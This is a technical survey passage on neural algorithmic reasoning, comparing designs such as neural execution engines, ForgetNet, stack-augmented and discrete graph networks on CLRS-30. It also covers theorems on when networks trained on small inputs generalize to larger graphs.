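In *Neural Execution Engines*, Yan, Swersky and colleagues (2020) first trained an ordinary transformer, a network built from attention layers, on selection sort. This algorithm repeatedly finds the smallest remaining number and adds it to the end of the sorted list. The transformer was trained on lists of up to 8 integers, and its accuracy fell below 10% on lists of 100. Its attention weights picked out single numbers for about the first eight outputs, then spread over many numbers, and the network often repeated outputs.

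The researchers solved this by hiding the elements the algorithm had finished with. The network outputs the smallest visible number and a pointer to its position. Before the next call, a small second network uses the pointer to update the mask, which records the hidden elements. Every call then only has to find a minimum.

The network takes in each number as eight bits, with one learned vector for each bit position. It therefore needs only eight vectors for 256 numbers, and it can handle numbers that never appeared in training. An addition subroutine trained on 89 of the 256 numbers scored 100%, and one trained on 64 scored 96.5%.

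For Dijkstra's algorithm, a fixed program calls the trained subroutines. One adds edge lengths to the distance of the current node, another keeps the smaller of the old and new distances, and a third finds the nearest unfinished node. The two that find minimums reuse the network trained for sorting. The system trained on inputs of at most 8 elements and scored 100% at 25, 50, 75 and 100 elements on selection sort, merge sort, shortest paths and minimum spanning trees. The only errors Yan and colleagues report in these tests were on shortest paths, where it scored 99.99% at 92 nodes and 99.98% at 97. The design stores distances in eight bits, so it cannot handle paths longer than 255.

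Li, Gimeno and colleagues (2020), in *Strong Generalization and Efficiency in Neural Programs*, showed how much generalization to longer lists depends on the information a network receives at each step. They trained two networks to imitate a sorting program on lists of 10 to 20 elements. The first received the comparisons between all pairs of elements and could swap any two. It sorted every test list of 10 or 20 elements, 72% of those with 5, and none with 40 or more.

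The second network used four position markers. It received only the order of the markers and comparisons among the marked elements and their immediate neighbours. It could swap a marked element with the next one, move a marker by one place, or copy one marker's position to another. The network sorted every test list, including those with 1,000 elements. Its input has the same size and format for any list, so a longer list mainly adds steps.

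### Dropping the carried state

In the standard CLRS design, the processor receives the current hints and the node vectors from the previous step. Bohde, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Markov Property of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, argue that the old vectors are unnecessary. The hints in CLRS-30 describe the algorithm's complete state, which determines the next step. This is called the Markov property. In insertion sort, for example, the next order of the list depends only on the current order and the element to insert.

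Their first design, ForgetNet, removes the old vectors. Let $\bar{x}_i^{(t)}$ be the encoded input and hints for node $i$ at step $t$, and $h_i^{(t-1)}$ its vector from the previous step. The processor's input for that node is

$$\text{standard: } \left[\bar{x}_i^{(t)},\ h_i^{(t-1)}\right], \qquad \text{ForgetNet: } \bar{x}_i^{(t)}, \qquad \text{G-ForgetNet: } \left[\bar{x}_i^{(t)},\ g_i^{(t)} \odot h_i^{(t-1)}\right]$$

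The third version, G-ForgetNet, addresses a training problem. Early in training, the predicted hints are often wrong, and in ForgetNet every later step has to start from them. The learned gate $g_i^{(t)}$ lets some of the old vector through, which gives the network another source of information. A penalty on the size of the gate then encourages it to close as the predictions improve:

$$\mathcal{L}^{(t)} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{hint}}^{(t)} + \lambda \sum_i \left\| g_i^{(t)} \right\|$$

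The table gives node-level scores at 64 nodes, in percent, averaged over ten runs. The baseline average is the mean of its thirty task scores.

| Task | Baseline | ForgetNet | G-ForgetNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth-first search | 30.3 | 97.1 | 74.3 |
| Insertion sort | 70.6 | 95.2 | 98.4 |
| Topological sort | 84.7 | 92.6 | 99.9 |
| Bridges | 89.6 | 94.7 | 99.4 |
| Naive string matching | 80.3 | 62.2 | 97.0 |
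| Floyd-Warshall | 53.0 | 38.1 | 56.3 |
| Heapsort | 48.1 | 46.9 | 57.5 |
| Quickselect | 1.5 | 1.6 | 6.3 |
| Average of 30 tasks | 73.2 | 79.0 | 82.9 |

ForgetNet beat the baseline on 23 tasks, and G-ForgetNet did so on all 30. On Floyd-Warshall, the gated vectors shrank almost to zero during training, as Bohde and colleagues intended. Without the penalty, they shrank less and the scores were lower. The gate hurt most clearly on depth-first search, where ForgetNet, which carries no vectors forward, scored 23 points higher than G-ForgetNet.

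Neither version is exact across the benchmark, although G-ForgetNet scored above 99% on nine tasks. Dropping the carried vectors stops errors from building up in them, but a larger graph can still give the processor unfamiliar inputs within a single step. The stateless search network that Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi tested made errors on 800-node graphs, where nodes had far more neighbours than in training.

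### A stack for depth-first search

Depth-first search needs a record of where to return when it reaches a dead end. A recursive program keeps this record on a stack, a store from which the last item added is the first removed. In the five-node graph from the first section, with edges 1–2, 1–3, 2–4, 3–4 and 4–5, the search goes from node 1 to 2, 4 and then 3, where it has no unvisited neighbour left. The stack then holds the paused searches at nodes 1, 2 and 4. Removing the top item returns the search to node 4, and from there it reaches node 5.

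*Recursive Algorithmic Reasoning* (Jürß, Jayalath and Veličković, 2023) gave a graph network such a stack. At each step, the network predicts whether to add an item, remove one or leave the stack unchanged, and it trains on the reference algorithm's operations. In the best version, each item contains one vector per node, and the top item is part of the input for the next step.

They also changed the hints and the output. The standard hints include the parent of every node, so a network can backtrack without a stack. The new hints mostly describe only the current node, and the network no longer carries its old vectors forward. Ordinary code records each predicted parent in a table as the search proceeds, so the network doesn't have to produce all the parents at the end.

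The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs, after training on graphs of up to 32 nodes.

| Design | 32 nodes | 96 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Design from Ibarz and colleagues | 99.8 | 53.9 |
| Stack with a vector for every node | 100 | 100 |
| The same, with carried vectors restored | 100 | 99.8 |
| Single stack for the whole graph | 98.0 | 73.0 |
| Single stack, without the output table | 50.5 | 25.1 |
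| Single stack, without teacher forcing | 71.7 | 43.9 |
| New hints and output table, no stack or carried vectors | 65.3 | 72.9 |

With a single stack for the whole graph, accuracy at 96 nodes was no better than with no stack, so the stack alone does not explain the perfect score. Much of the improvement over the older design came from the new hints and output table, and the rest came from the vectors for every node. The test graphs also differ from those in CLRS-30, because Jürß and colleagues replaced 15% of the random graphs with binary trees.

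### Finite states and hard choices

In *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova restrict each node and edge to one of a fixed number of states between steps. In breadth-first search, for example, a node's state can record whether the search has reached it.

At each step, a node first selects which neighbour's message to use. Ordinary attention weights the messages with a softmax, like the one Mirjanić and colleagues tried in place of a maximum. Adding neighbours reduces each one's weight, even if the scores stay the same. At a temperature of 1, if the right neighbour's score is 5 higher than all the others, it gets 91% of the weight among 16 neighbours but only 8% among 1,600. The discrete model uses hard attention, which gives all the weight to the highest score, so each node receives exactly one message per attention head however many neighbours it has. To make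 this trainable, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova start with a temperature of 3.0 and lower it to 0.01 during training.

The network then uses the node's old state and the message to score each possible new state, and keeps only the highest-scoring one. A numerical error too small to change which state scores highest therefore doesn't carry over to the next step.

Edge lengths and distances would lose information if the network squeezed them into a few states, so the design stores them separately. They affect the states only through attention, where an extra bit marks the edge with the smallest or largest number among those leading to a node. The states in turn control exact operations on the numbers. If $s_i$ is the number stored at node $i$ and $s_{ij}$ the number on the edge from $i$ to $j$, the updates are

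$$s_{ij}' = \text{inc}(e_{ij}) + \text{keep}(e_{ij})\, s_{ij} + \text{push}(x_i)\, s_i$$

$$s_i' = \text{inc}(x_i) + \text{keep}(x_i)\, s_i + \sum_{j \in N_i} \text{push}(e_{ji})\, s_{ji}$$

Here $x_i$ and $e_{ij}$ are the node and edge states, and the learned functions inc, keep and push return only 0 or 1. Suppose node $i$ is at distance 3 and an edge of length 2 leads to node $j$. The edge keeps its 2 and receives the 3, so it holds 5. It then passes the 5 to node $j$, which discards its old number. Ordinary code performs the addition, so the network only has to learn when to add. Large distances therefore don't cause the errors they caused in the simplified Bellman-Ford network.

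The network trains with teacher forcing, which gives it the true state at every step. The usual drawback of teacher forcing mostly disappears because a correct transition produces exactly the state that the network trained on. A wrong state could still cause later errors. *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (2025) adds a self-correction scheme to a recurrent transformer that also uses discrete internal states.

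Rodionov and Prokhorenkova tested the discrete reasoner on breadth-first search, depth-first search, shortest paths, Prim's algorithm, maximal independent sets and eccentricity. Training used 1,000 updates on batches of 32 graphs and took less than an hour on one GPU. Over five seeds, the reasoner had 100% graph accuracy on all six tasks at 16, 80, 160, 800 and 1,600 nodes. One network trained on all six tasks also had perfect scores.

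The model was also tested on four of these tasks with the denser 64-node graphs of CLRS-30, and it was perfect on all four. Without discrete states, the same processor did no better than the baselines. But rounding alone may not be enough. According to Mohsenvand, Mahdavi and colleagues found no gain from rounding the carried vectors of an otherwise standard network.

#### Checking the trained network

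Because the number of states is finite, the trained network can be checked case by case. A node's next state depends only on its current state and the messages it receives, and each message depends only on the states of the nodes and edges involved. With six node states and one attention head, for example, there are at most 36 combinations of a node's own state and the sender's, whether the graph has 10 nodes or 10,000.

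The attention also needs checking, because it has to select the right neighbour. For every pair of states, the extra bit for the smallest or largest number should raise an edge's score, so that the number settles ties between equally important neighbours. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova checked the transitions and attention of their trained models by hand and found them correct, so the models follow the reference algorithms on graphs of any size.

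This guarantee doesn't cover when to stop, because the number of steps comes from running the reference algorithm. Training from another starting point could also fail to find a correct model, although the check would detect this. With one message per head, a node cannot average all its neighbours' values in a single step, so the current version cannot reproduce some CLRS-30 algorithms at one hint per step.

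### Insertion sort, one exchange at a time

Mylonas and Spyropoulos adapted the discrete approach to sorting after finding that the usual insertion-sort network did not follow its hints. Their model, Discrete Neural Insertion Sort, arranges the list as a chain in which each position exchanges messages only with its neighbours. It moves each inserted number left one place at a time, whereas CLRS-30 treats the whole insertion as one step.

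Each position has one of six states. *k* marks the number being inserted, *i* the number to its left, *j* the position where the insertion began, and *next* the position that will become *j*. A position can also be both *j* and *k*, or have no role. The table shows the paper's example of inserting 3 into the sorted part of the list.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Position 5 |
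|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 4 | 6 (*i*) | 3 (*j*, *k*) | 7 (*next*) |
| After step 1 | 2 | 4 (*i*) | 3 (*k*) | 6 (*j*) | 7 (*next*) |
| After step 2 | 2 (*i*) | 3 (*k*) | 4 | 6 (*j*) | 7 (*next*) |
| After step 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 (*i*) | 7 (*j*, *k*) |

One part of the network moves the numbers. For each pair of neighbours, it receives their states and a bit that records which number is larger, and it outputs a gate $g_{uv}$ of 0 or 1 that controls whether position $v$ takes the number from position $u$:

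$$s_v' = \sum_{u \in N_v} g_{uv}\, s_u + \left(1 - \sum_{u \in N_v} g_{uv}\right) s_v$$

At step 1, the gates in both directions between 6 and 3 are 1, so the numbers swap places. All other gates are 0, and the remaining numbers stay where they are.

A separate part of the model updates the states. This is harder at step 3, where 2 is smaller than 3 and the insertion ends. Position 5 must now become *j*, but it is too far away to receive the information that the insertion has ended from its neighbours in one step. The model therefore includes a virtual node, which collects information from every edge and sends a summary to every position.

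The model was trained on lists of 16 numbers, with the true state at every step. In testing, it ran on its own predictions and correctly sorted every list of 16, 64 and 128 numbers. A random list of 128 numbers needs about 4,000 exchanges on average, compared with 60 for a list of 16, so the model made long sequences of correct decisions.

This result depended on also training the virtual node to predict whether the current insertion would continue or end. Without that target, the model sorted no lists, even at 16 numbers. It still had the chain, the comparison bits and the correct states and numbers as targets, and the virtual node still received the information it needed, but training did not find the rule.

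The virtual node may also limit the input length the model can handle. It uses ordinary soft attention over all the edges, and there are 30 edges for 16 numbers and 254 for 128. The one or two edges that matter have to outweigh more and more others as the input grows, so perfect scores at 128 don't guarantee correct sorting at every length.

### Exact results without labelled states

The exact designs described so far learn from the reference algorithm's states or actions. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova also tried to train their discrete reasoner without hints. They tried this only on breadth-first search, because it needs few states and steps. They varied the training sizes, number of states, temperature schedule and length of training, but no model reached a perfect validation score.

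The best models used their states to record each node's distance from the source. A model with $k$ states could do this for about $k$ layers of the graph, and most of its correct pointers were in those layers. This method works on small graphs but fails on deeper ones. A model with only two node states and two edge states couldn't count layers this way. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova argue that such a small model would have to generalize to every size if it scored perfectly on sufficiently varied validation graphs.

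Mohsenvand later obtained exact results from answers alone with an attention layer that makes comparisons internally. For each pair of items $(a, b)$ and each possible third item $k$, the layer applies learned tests to the pairs $(a, k)$ and $(k, b)$. It counts how many third items pass each test, then keeps only bits that record whether one count is larger than another or equal to it. At the next step, it rebuilds everything else from the input and these bits.

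Exact counts matter for finding the largest item in a set, because an item is the largest if the number of items that outrank it is zero. After training on sets of at most 16 items, the layer with exact counts was right on at least 99.95% of sets at every size up to 16,384, with all ten seeds. A similar network trained with soft counts fell to 42% at 4,096 items. Replacing its soft counts with exact ones, without changing the weights, raised accuracy to at least 99.96%, so the network had learned the right comparisons and the errors came from how it combined them.

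The same kind of layer solved depth-first search on every graph at 64, 96 and 128 nodes. It was right on every test input for nine of the twelve CLRS-30 tasks whose answers depend on the input numbers only through comparisons. The other 18 tasks use Mohsenvand's general block, which carries continuous numbers. Both the exact layer and the general block need a lot of computation on large inputs.

*Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) uses a less detailed form of step-by-step training. Its small network moves around a grid, reading and writing one symbol at a time. The network trains on what an expert program reads, writes and does next, but never on the program's internal state. The grid can grow as needed, so the network doesn't have to store a long calculation.

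After training on 25 examples of binary addition with at most 3 digits, the network passed every test up to 5,000 digits, the longest length tested. For binary multiplication, it trained on 100 examples with at most 5 digits and passed every test up to 1,000 digits, again the longest length tested. The tests at each length used ten random pairs of numbers. They also included pairs made of a single repeated digit, because an earlier network had done well on random numbers but failed on repeated digits.

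A model can score perfectly without discrete states. *FloydNet* improved from nearly perfect to consistently 100% on sorting when new examples were generated throughout training. But its vectors are continuous, so there is no short list of states to check one by one.

### How much of the algorithm is supplied by hand?

| Design | Training size | Largest test | Score at that size | Tasks | Supplied by hand |
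|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural execution engines | Up to 8 | 100 | 100% | Two sorting algorithms, shortest paths, spanning trees | Order of subroutines, binary numbers, intermediate results |
| Position markers | 10–20 | 1,000 | 100% | Sorting | Markers, comparisons, instructions, a teacher's actions |
| ForgetNet | Up to 16 | 64 | 79.0% average | All of CLRS-30 | Hints with the complete state |
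| G-ForgetNet | Up to 16 | 64 | 82.9% average | All of CLRS-30 | The same, and a penalty weight for each task |
| Stack with a vector for every node | Up to 32 | 96 | 100% | Depth-first search | Stack and its correct operations, revised hints, output table |
| Discrete reasoner | Up to 16 | 1,600 | 100% | Six graph tasks | True states, exact arithmetic, number of steps |
| Discrete insertion sort | 16 | 128 | 100% | Insertion sort | Chain, comparisons, six states, end-of-insertion labels |
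| Mohsenvand's exact layer | Up to 16 | 128 | 100% | Depth-first search | Pair structure, counting and comparison |
| Grid network | Up to 3 digits | 5,000 digits | No errors found | Binary addition | Grid, read and write operations, an expert's actions |

One objection is that these models are partly programmed. In the insertion-sort model, the researchers supply the comparisons, the possible states and a label for the end of each insertion. The network only has to learn a small set of rules that a programmer could write in a few lines. Mylonas and Spyropoulos acknowledge that reliable execution required specifying much of the solution in advance. Jürß and colleagues note that the correct stack operations are usually available only when the algorithm is already known.

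Giving a network an interface does not always determine which algorithm it learns. Li and colleagues gave their sorting network instructions for swapping elements and calling functions, then used reinforcement learning to reward shorter runs. The network sorted 1,000 elements in 25,635 steps on average, compared with 27,634 for the quicksort program it had learned from, although it had trained only on lists of 30 to 50 elements. The speed gain did not always carry over to larger inputs. Another network, which searched sorted lists, took fewer steps than binary search near its training sizes but about four times as many at 1,000 elements, though its answers were still correct.

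A learned rule can also work on tasks other than its original one. Yan and colleagues' minimum-finding network worked in both sorting and graph algorithms without retraining. Papazov and colleagues used examples from five programs to train a network to carry out programs written on its grid. The network also ran five new programs correctly up to the test limit.

Verification is a weaker answer to the objection. Checking the discrete reasoner can rule out hidden shortcuts, which test scores cannot. But the check compares the network's transitions with those of a known algorithm, so anyone who can perform it could also run the algorithm directly.

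The case for a learned version is stronger when it has to work with another network. Mohsenvand connected the exact layer to a 7-billion-parameter language model that read statements such as "Maria Lopez is the mother of Tom Baker". The layer learned from yes-or-no answers how to combine these statements to decide whether one person was another's ancestor. After training with at most 16 statements, it answered every test question with 1,000 statements correctly on all six seeds, while the language model alone fell to 44%.

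## When can correctness at every size be proved?

Researchers can prove for only a few algorithms that training will give accurate answers at every size. The strongest results are for Bellman-Ford, but they cover only a fixed number of the algorithm's steps. They also require a graph network with a built-in minimum operation, a penalty on the network's weights, and specially chosen training graphs. Most of the CLRS-30 tasks have no such theorem.

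Rodionov and Prokhorenkova checked every state transition of a discrete model. This method proves that one trained network is correct, whereas a theorem about training covers every network that meets its assumptions.

### Straight lines outside the training range

Suppose that a node in a Bellman-Ford run has a current distance of 7. Its three neighbours are at distances 3, 1 and 4, and the edges from them have lengths 2, 5 and 0.5. The routes through the neighbours have lengths

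$$3 + 2 = 5, \qquad 1 + 5 = 6, \qquad 4 + 0.5 = 4.5$$

The new distance is the smallest of 7, 5, 6 and 4.5, which is 4.5. The update computes a linear sum for each neighbour, then applies a nonlinear minimum to the results.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, show why it matters which of these operations the network has to learn. They first prove that the predictions of the small feedforward networks inside a graph network approach a straight line in any direction away from the origin. The proof assumes an infinitely wide, two-layer network with ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, and training that minimises squared error in infinitely small steps.

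For example, a network might fit $x^2$ perfectly up to $x = 1$, where the slope is 2, and then continue in a straight line. At $x = 3$ it would predict 5 instead of 9. In experiments with ordinary networks of various widths and depths, predictions became almost exactly linear just outside the training range.

The network can still learn a linear function everywhere. A second theorem guarantees this if there are enough training examples and they extend in every direction from the origin. Bellman-Ford data don't extend in every direction, because distances and edge lengths are never negative, so the theorem only indirectly supports good results on shortest paths.

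In a graph network that takes a minimum over messages, the small networks only have to learn the sum of a distance and an edge length. With sum aggregation, they have to produce the minimum themselves. One way is to use exponentials and a logarithm:

$$-\tfrac{1}{10}\ln\left(e^{-10 \times 5} + e^{-10 \times 6} + e^{-10 \times 4.5}\right) \approx 4.499$$

A network can approximate both functions within its training range, but outside it the approximations continue as straight lines and the result is wrong.

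Xu and colleagues hypothesize that a network can extrapolate if its design or its input already contains the algorithm's non-linear operations, so that the trained parts only have to learn linear ones. They call this linear algorithmic alignment and prove it for one simple task, finding the largest number of neighbours of any node in a graph. The proof assumes identical node features, a one-layer network of infinite width that takes a maximum over nodes, and training graphs whose largest and smallest neighbour counts vary enough. They also prove that networks using only sums do not extrapolate well on this task.

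They tested the hypothesis on this task and on shortest paths, using graphs with new sizes, structures, edge lengths and node features. Networks that used the maximum or minimum, whichever suited the task, had much lower errors than networks that used sums. The choice mattered less on graphs like those in training, where a network can learn an approximation.

Errors also depended on the structure of the training graphs. On the neighbour-count task, errors were higher after training on cycles, ladders or graphs in which every node had four neighbours. On shortest paths, errors were higher when the training graphs were very sparse or very dense.

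Alignment with an algorithm does not guarantee that a network will generalize. The only non-linear operation in Mirjanić and colleagues' simplified Bellman-Ford network was a maximum, yet the network failed on distances outside its training range.

### Perfect on small graphs, wrong on large ones

A graph in which every node has four neighbours has twice as many edges as nodes. A network trained to count edges on such graphs can therefore always be right on them by outputting 2 for every node and adding up the results. On graphs where every node has eight neighbours, the same network counts only half of the edges.

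Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues (2020), in *From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*, prove that such solutions exist for a wide range of tasks. They define a node's *$d$-pattern* as the information it can receive about its surroundings in $d$ rounds of message passing. Without node features, the 1-pattern is the node's number of neighbours, and the 2-pattern adds the number of neighbours each of those has. A network with $d$ layers always gives the same output for two nodes with the same $d$-pattern.

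Their theorem for whole-graph answers assumes that a network with $d$ layers can solve the task at every size, that each large test graph contains at least one $d$-pattern absent from training, and that the set of possible graphs is finite. Under these assumptions, there is a network with at most three more layers that is perfect on the training graphs but has an arbitrarily large error on every test graph. The extra layers can detect an unseen pattern and change the output only when it appears.

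When a network gives an answer at each node, its possible error rate depends on how common the unfamiliar patterns are. If a group of patterns accounts for 0.1% of training nodes but 60% of nodes in larger graphs, there is a network with an error rate of only about 0.1% in training but 60% on the larger graphs.

The theorems don't show that training will find a bad solution, so Yehudai and colleagues tested this separately. They labelled random graphs with the outputs of a fixed network and trained a second network to reproduce those labels, so a solution that works at every size existed. The training graphs had 40 to 50 nodes and an edge probability of 0.3.

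The trained networks had almost no error on small validation graphs. Their errors grew on larger graphs, of up to 150 nodes, when the edge probability stayed the same, which gave each node more neighbours. The networks generalized much better when the researchers lowered the probability to keep the number of neighbours constant. On 100-node graphs, the error was lowest at a probability of 0.15, which gives about 15 neighbours per node, close to the training average.

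Mahdavi and colleagues object that this analysis reveals little about algorithmic tasks. An algorithm can take more steps than the graph has nodes, so a node's surroundings often include the whole graph by the end of the run. Nearly every larger graph then contains unseen patterns, so under the theorem a bad solution is possible for nearly every task. The theorem therefore cannot explain why networks do well on breadth-first search but struggle with depth-first search.

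In CLRS-30, larger graphs have new position labels, which can make a node unlike any seen in training before it receives any messages. The theorems also assume a fixed set of node categories and no information on edges, so they don't apply to graphs with edge lengths. The evidence that neighbour counts affect accuracy on CLRS-30 tasks comes from experiments, not from this theory.

### Bellman-Ford from a few small paths

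In 2022, Mahdavi and colleagues wrote that finding sufficient conditions for generalization on algorithmic tasks was an open question. *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* (Nerem, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives such conditions for a fixed number $K$ of Bellman-Ford steps.

The proofs assume a graph network with minimum aggregation, ReLU units and at least $K$ layers for $K$ steps of the algorithm. Edge lengths cannot be negative, and nodes not yet reached start with a number larger than the total length of all edges. The training set must include certain small graphs, most of them paths. For two steps, these include three-edge paths in which the first edge has a length from 0 to 4, another has length 0 or 5, and the remaining edge has length 0.

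The loss is the average error in distance plus a penalty $\eta$ for every non-zero weight. The final assumption is that training brings this loss within $\varepsilon$ of its lowest possible value, where

$$0 < \varepsilon < \eta < \frac{1}{2M(mL + mK + K)}$$

Here $M$ is the number of reachable nodes in the training set, $L$ is the number of layers in the graph network, and $m$ is the number of layers in each small network inside it. Under these conditions, every $K$-step distance the network computes on every graph is within a factor of $1 \pm M\varepsilon$ of the correct one.

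The proof works by counting weights. The network can carry out the $K$ steps exactly with $mL + mK + K$ non-zero weights, and it cannot fit the chosen graphs accurately with fewer. When $m$, $L$ and $K$ are all 2, the minimum is 10, which is also the number of connections in the circuit that He and colleagues extracted. An eleventh non-zero weight would add $\eta$ to the loss, which is more than the permitted excess $\varepsilon$, so the trained network must have exactly 10.

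With so few weights, every step reduces to

$$h_v' = \mu \min_{u \in N_v}\left(h_u + \nu\, w_{uv}\right)$$

where $\mu$ and $\nu$ are two learned numbers for that step and $N_v$ includes the node itself. The network may double all distances at one step and halve them at the next, but wrong values that don't cancel out cause errors on the training paths. A low loss therefore forces the network to be close to Bellman-Ford.

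Suppose the training set has 50 reachable nodes and the minimum number of weights is 10. The penalty $\eta$ must then be below 0.001. If the loss is within 0.0001 of its minimum, every two-step distance is within 0.5% of the correct value on a graph of any size. Researchers can check whether the loss is this close after training because they know the minimum.

The guarantee holds for graphs with any number of nodes, but only for a fixed number of steps. To find longer paths, Nerem and colleagues run the trained network repeatedly, which can compound its errors. A path of 1,000 edges needs 500 runs of a two-step network. If each run can add 0.5% to the distance, the upper bound on the final distance is about 12 times the correct value. Actual errors could be much smaller, but the theorem would no longer guarantee a useful answer.

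Gradient-based training can't directly minimise the number of non-zero weights, because that number doesn't change smoothly, so in their experiments Nerem and colleagues penalised the sum of the weights' absolute values instead. They trained a network on two steps and tested it on sparse random graphs, running it once to compute two steps and three times to compute six. The table gives the average relative error.

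| Nodes | Two steps, no penalty | Two steps, with penalty | Six steps, no penalty | Six steps, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.02% | 0.36% | 6.17% | 0.22% |
| 500 | 2.42% | 0.36% | 8.81% | 0.29% |
| 1,000 | 1.83% | 0.35% | 9.51% | 0.41% |

Even without the penalty, the error over two steps did not grow with the number of nodes. The penalty made the network more accurate and kept errors from building up over repeated runs.

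### Which algorithms can be learned from finitely many graphs?

*Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2026) extends the guarantees beyond Bellman-Ford. Its general theorem requires a distance between inputs under which a finite set of examples comes close to every possible input, including graphs of all sizes. It also assumes limits on how fast the correct answer and the network's output can change with that distance. Finally, networks that respect the limit on their output must be able to approximate the algorithm as closely as desired.

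Take a new graph $x$ and the closest training graph $x_i$. If $f$ is the network and $f^*$ the algorithm, the error on the new graph satisfies

$$|f(x) - f^*(x)| \le |f(x) - f(x_i)| + |f(x_i) - f^*(x_i)| + |f^*(x_i) - f^*(x)|$$

Suppose that the two graphs are 0.01 apart and that both functions change by at most 2 per unit of distance. Each function's value then differs by at most 0.02 between the graphs. If the network's error on the training graph is at most 0.01, its error on the new graph is at most 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.05. A penalty during training keeps the network's output from changing faster than the limit allows.

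Finitely many examples can represent graphs of every size because some aggregation functions, such as an average, ignore the number of neighbours. Wittig and colleagues prove that networks with a fixed number of layers meet the requirement if they use an average, a maximum, a minimum or a suitably normalized sum, and their inputs are bounded.

These results cover PageRank, which scores nodes by the scores of their neighbours, and a fixed number of Bellman-Ford steps. With a damping factor of 0.85, PageRank's remaining error after $K$ steps is at most $0.85^K$, so 29 steps bring it below 0.01 on a graph of any size. No fixed number of steps is enough to find shortest paths on every graph, because paths with more edges need more steps.

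The results also cover the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Wittig and colleagues rewrite it as a shortest-path problem in which each step corresponds to one item. The guarantee holds as the weight limit grows without bound, but the number of items must stay bounded.

Unnormalized sums don't meet the theorem's requirement. If every node in a graph is connected to every other and sends the message 1, the sum at each node is its number of neighbours, which grows without limit as the graph grows. If the output can change by at most $B$ per unit of distance, graphs with different neighbour counts must be at least $1/B$ apart, so no finite set can come close to all of them.

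The theorem gives no guarantee for a network with sums unless the number of neighbours is bounded, though such a network may still be able to learn an algorithm. This is consistent with the experiments of Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi, in which replacing averages with sums made many more networks fail on dense graphs.

For Bellman-Ford, Wittig and colleagues also simplify the earlier guarantee. They need only $K + 1$ training paths, and their penalty is a weighted sum of absolute values, which ordinary training can minimise. If the loss is within $\varepsilon$ of its minimum, for $\varepsilon$ below 0.5, the network's estimate of a distance $x$ is off by at most $\varepsilon(x+1)$. But their guarantee requires the network to have exactly $K$ layers and reduce each message to a single number. The edge lengths in the training paths and the strength of the penalty also grow exponentially with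 $K$.

In tests on two or three steps, accuracy hardly changed with size. With the new penalty, the average error was 0.0032 at 64 nodes and 0.0033 at 1,024. With an ordinary absolute-value penalty, it was 0.0061 and 0.0056 at the same sizes. Networks whose input did not mark the source node had errors above 0.8, because they had no information about where the paths should start.

The general theorem is harder to use than the one for Bellman-Ford. It shows that a suitable training set exists, but finding one may take a lot of computation. The loss must also be lower when the set is larger, because one example can have a large error even when the average is small. For a maximum error of 0.1 with a million training graphs, the average loss must be below about 0.00000003. Wittig and colleagues don't prove that gradient descent will reach such a low loss.

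### How close are these conditions to CLRS-30?

The CLRS-30 benchmark meets some of the theorems' conditions. Its shortest-path tasks mark the source, and its standard message-passing network takes a maximum, which can also represent a minimum. But researchers usually train on random graphs without a sparsity penalty, and no theorem identifies a loss low enough to guarantee correct answers. The standard network also reuses the same weights at every step, and the number of steps often grows with the input. The Bellman-Ford guarantees assume a fixed number of layers, each with its own weights. Many of the best CLRS-30 networks use attention or store vectors for pairs of nodes, which these theorems don't cover.

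The required outputs also differ, since CLRS-30 requires pointers along the shortest paths, whereas the guarantees concern distances. If two routes have lengths 1.000 and 1.004 and each computed length can be off by 0.5%, the network may choose the longer route even though its distances meet the guarantee.

*Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* avoids approximate distances by encoding the algorithm's local rules as binary instructions. Training on these instructions provably recovers the rules exactly, but the proof assumes infinitely wide networks and a special encoding. In standard CLRS training, the model must instead learn the rules from examples of whole runs or final answers.

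The next table matches the thirty tasks to the closest of these theorems.

| CLRS-30 tasks | Closest result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Bellman-Ford | Distances after a fixed number of steps | Pointers, and runs of any length |
| Dijkstra, shortest paths in acyclic graphs | The same distances | Pointers, runs of any length, and the algorithms' own order of steps |
| Breadth-first search, depth-first search | Exact learning from binary instructions | Finite-width networks and standard training data |
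| Prim, Kruskal | A more expressive network can approximate the total weight of the tree | Which edges belong to the tree |
| Longest common subsequence | Dynamic programming with a fixed number of steps | Strings of any length |
| The other 22 tasks | None | |

The 22 tasks without a theorem include all the sorting, searching, string, geometry and greedy tasks, and maximum subarray. Five more are graph tasks: topological sort, articulation points, bridges, strongly connected components and Floyd-Warshall. The other two are matrix chain multiplication and the optimal binary search tree. Each step in these two sums the solutions of two smaller problems, so they don't directly fit the shortest-path form that Wittig and colleagues use for dynamic programming.

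## Can answers on large instances be trusted after training on small ones?

A perfect score on small instances is not enough reason to trust a network on large ones. Networks that tie at the training size can differ by 20 points at four times that size. On some tasks, though, a user can verify each answer on a large instance directly, without having to trust the network.

The question matters most when correct answers are available only for small instances. Minimum vertex cover, for example, is the problem of choosing the fewest nodes such that every edge has at least one of them as an endpoint. *Primal-Dual Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) notes that standard solvers quickly find the best cover of a small graph, but the computation grows exponentially with graph size. The paper reports that its network, trained on 16-node graphs, performed well on graphs of up to 1,024 nodes. Someone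 using the network on a much larger graph may have no exact answer to check its output against.

Fast algorithms can label CLRS-30 tasks at every size. Researchers can therefore train and select a network using only small labeled instances, then test it on large ones. Networks may generalize differently on problems such as vertex cover, where large instances are hard to label, so the results may not carry over.

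### Ties at the training size

The usual rule is to choose the network with the best validation score, but this often produces ties on CLRS-30. The table adds matrix chain multiplication to the two earlier examples from Mahdavi and colleagues.

| Task | Score at the training size | Score at 64 nodes | What differed between the networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articulation points | 100% | 69% to 88% | Architecture |
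| Matrix chain multiplication | 99.5% | About 60% or about 80% | Training run, even from the same starting weights |
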